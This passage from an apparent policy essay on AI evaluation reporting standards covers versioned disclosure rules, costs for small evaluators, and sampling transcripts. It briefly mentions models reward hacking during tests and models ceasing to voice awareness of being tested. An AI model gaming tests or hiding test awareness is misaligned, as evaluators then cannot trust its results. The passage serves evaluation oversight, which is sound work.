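Rules about what to disclose should last longer than rules about how to test. If a standard required evaluators to run every model with 2.5 million tokens, the results would already understate what recent models can do. Requiring them to state the token budget would be as useful now as it was two years ago. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. Reports should name the version they follow, so that a reader in 2028 can tell whether the evaluator left an item out of a 2026 report by choice or because nobody had thought of it yet.

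Some disclosure rules will still become outdated. For example, readers will learn less from a field for the model's written reasoning if models stop expressing their awareness of being tested. Standards bodies will have to add and remove items, and a draft that takes a year to become final may be partly obsolete by then.

### The cost for small evaluators

The International Network acknowledges that many third-party evaluators have limited resources, but it leaves open which practices they should prioritise and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. If governments made the longest checklist compulsory, small evaluators might stop publishing, and the work would pass to a few large organisations with closer ties to developers.

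Much of the information costs almost nothing to report, though. An evaluator already knows which harness it used, how many tokens it allowed and who paid for the work, and software such as Inspect can record many settings automatically. The audit also gives some reason to doubt that money is the main obstacle, since none of the 12 system cards reported elicitation in full, even though developers can afford it far more easily than most researchers who write benchmark papers.

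The checks themselves, such as testing human experts, repeating runs and reading transcripts, take the most time and money. Sampling can reduce some of this work. At ten minutes per transcript, reading all 400 from a test like the one by Dubois and colleagues would take about 67 hours, while reading a random sample of 60 would take 10. If the sample contained no reward hacking, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the rate in the whole set was below about 5%. That is good enough for an average success rate, but for a time horizon the evaluator should read every successful run.

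STREAM's two levels, minimum and full credit, are a sensible way to divide the reporting burden. Every evaluator could report the facts that cost little to report and mark the checks it didn't make as "not assessed". Regulators could require the full set only when a company uses an evaluation to justify releasing a model, and have the company pay the extra cost without giving it control over the findings.
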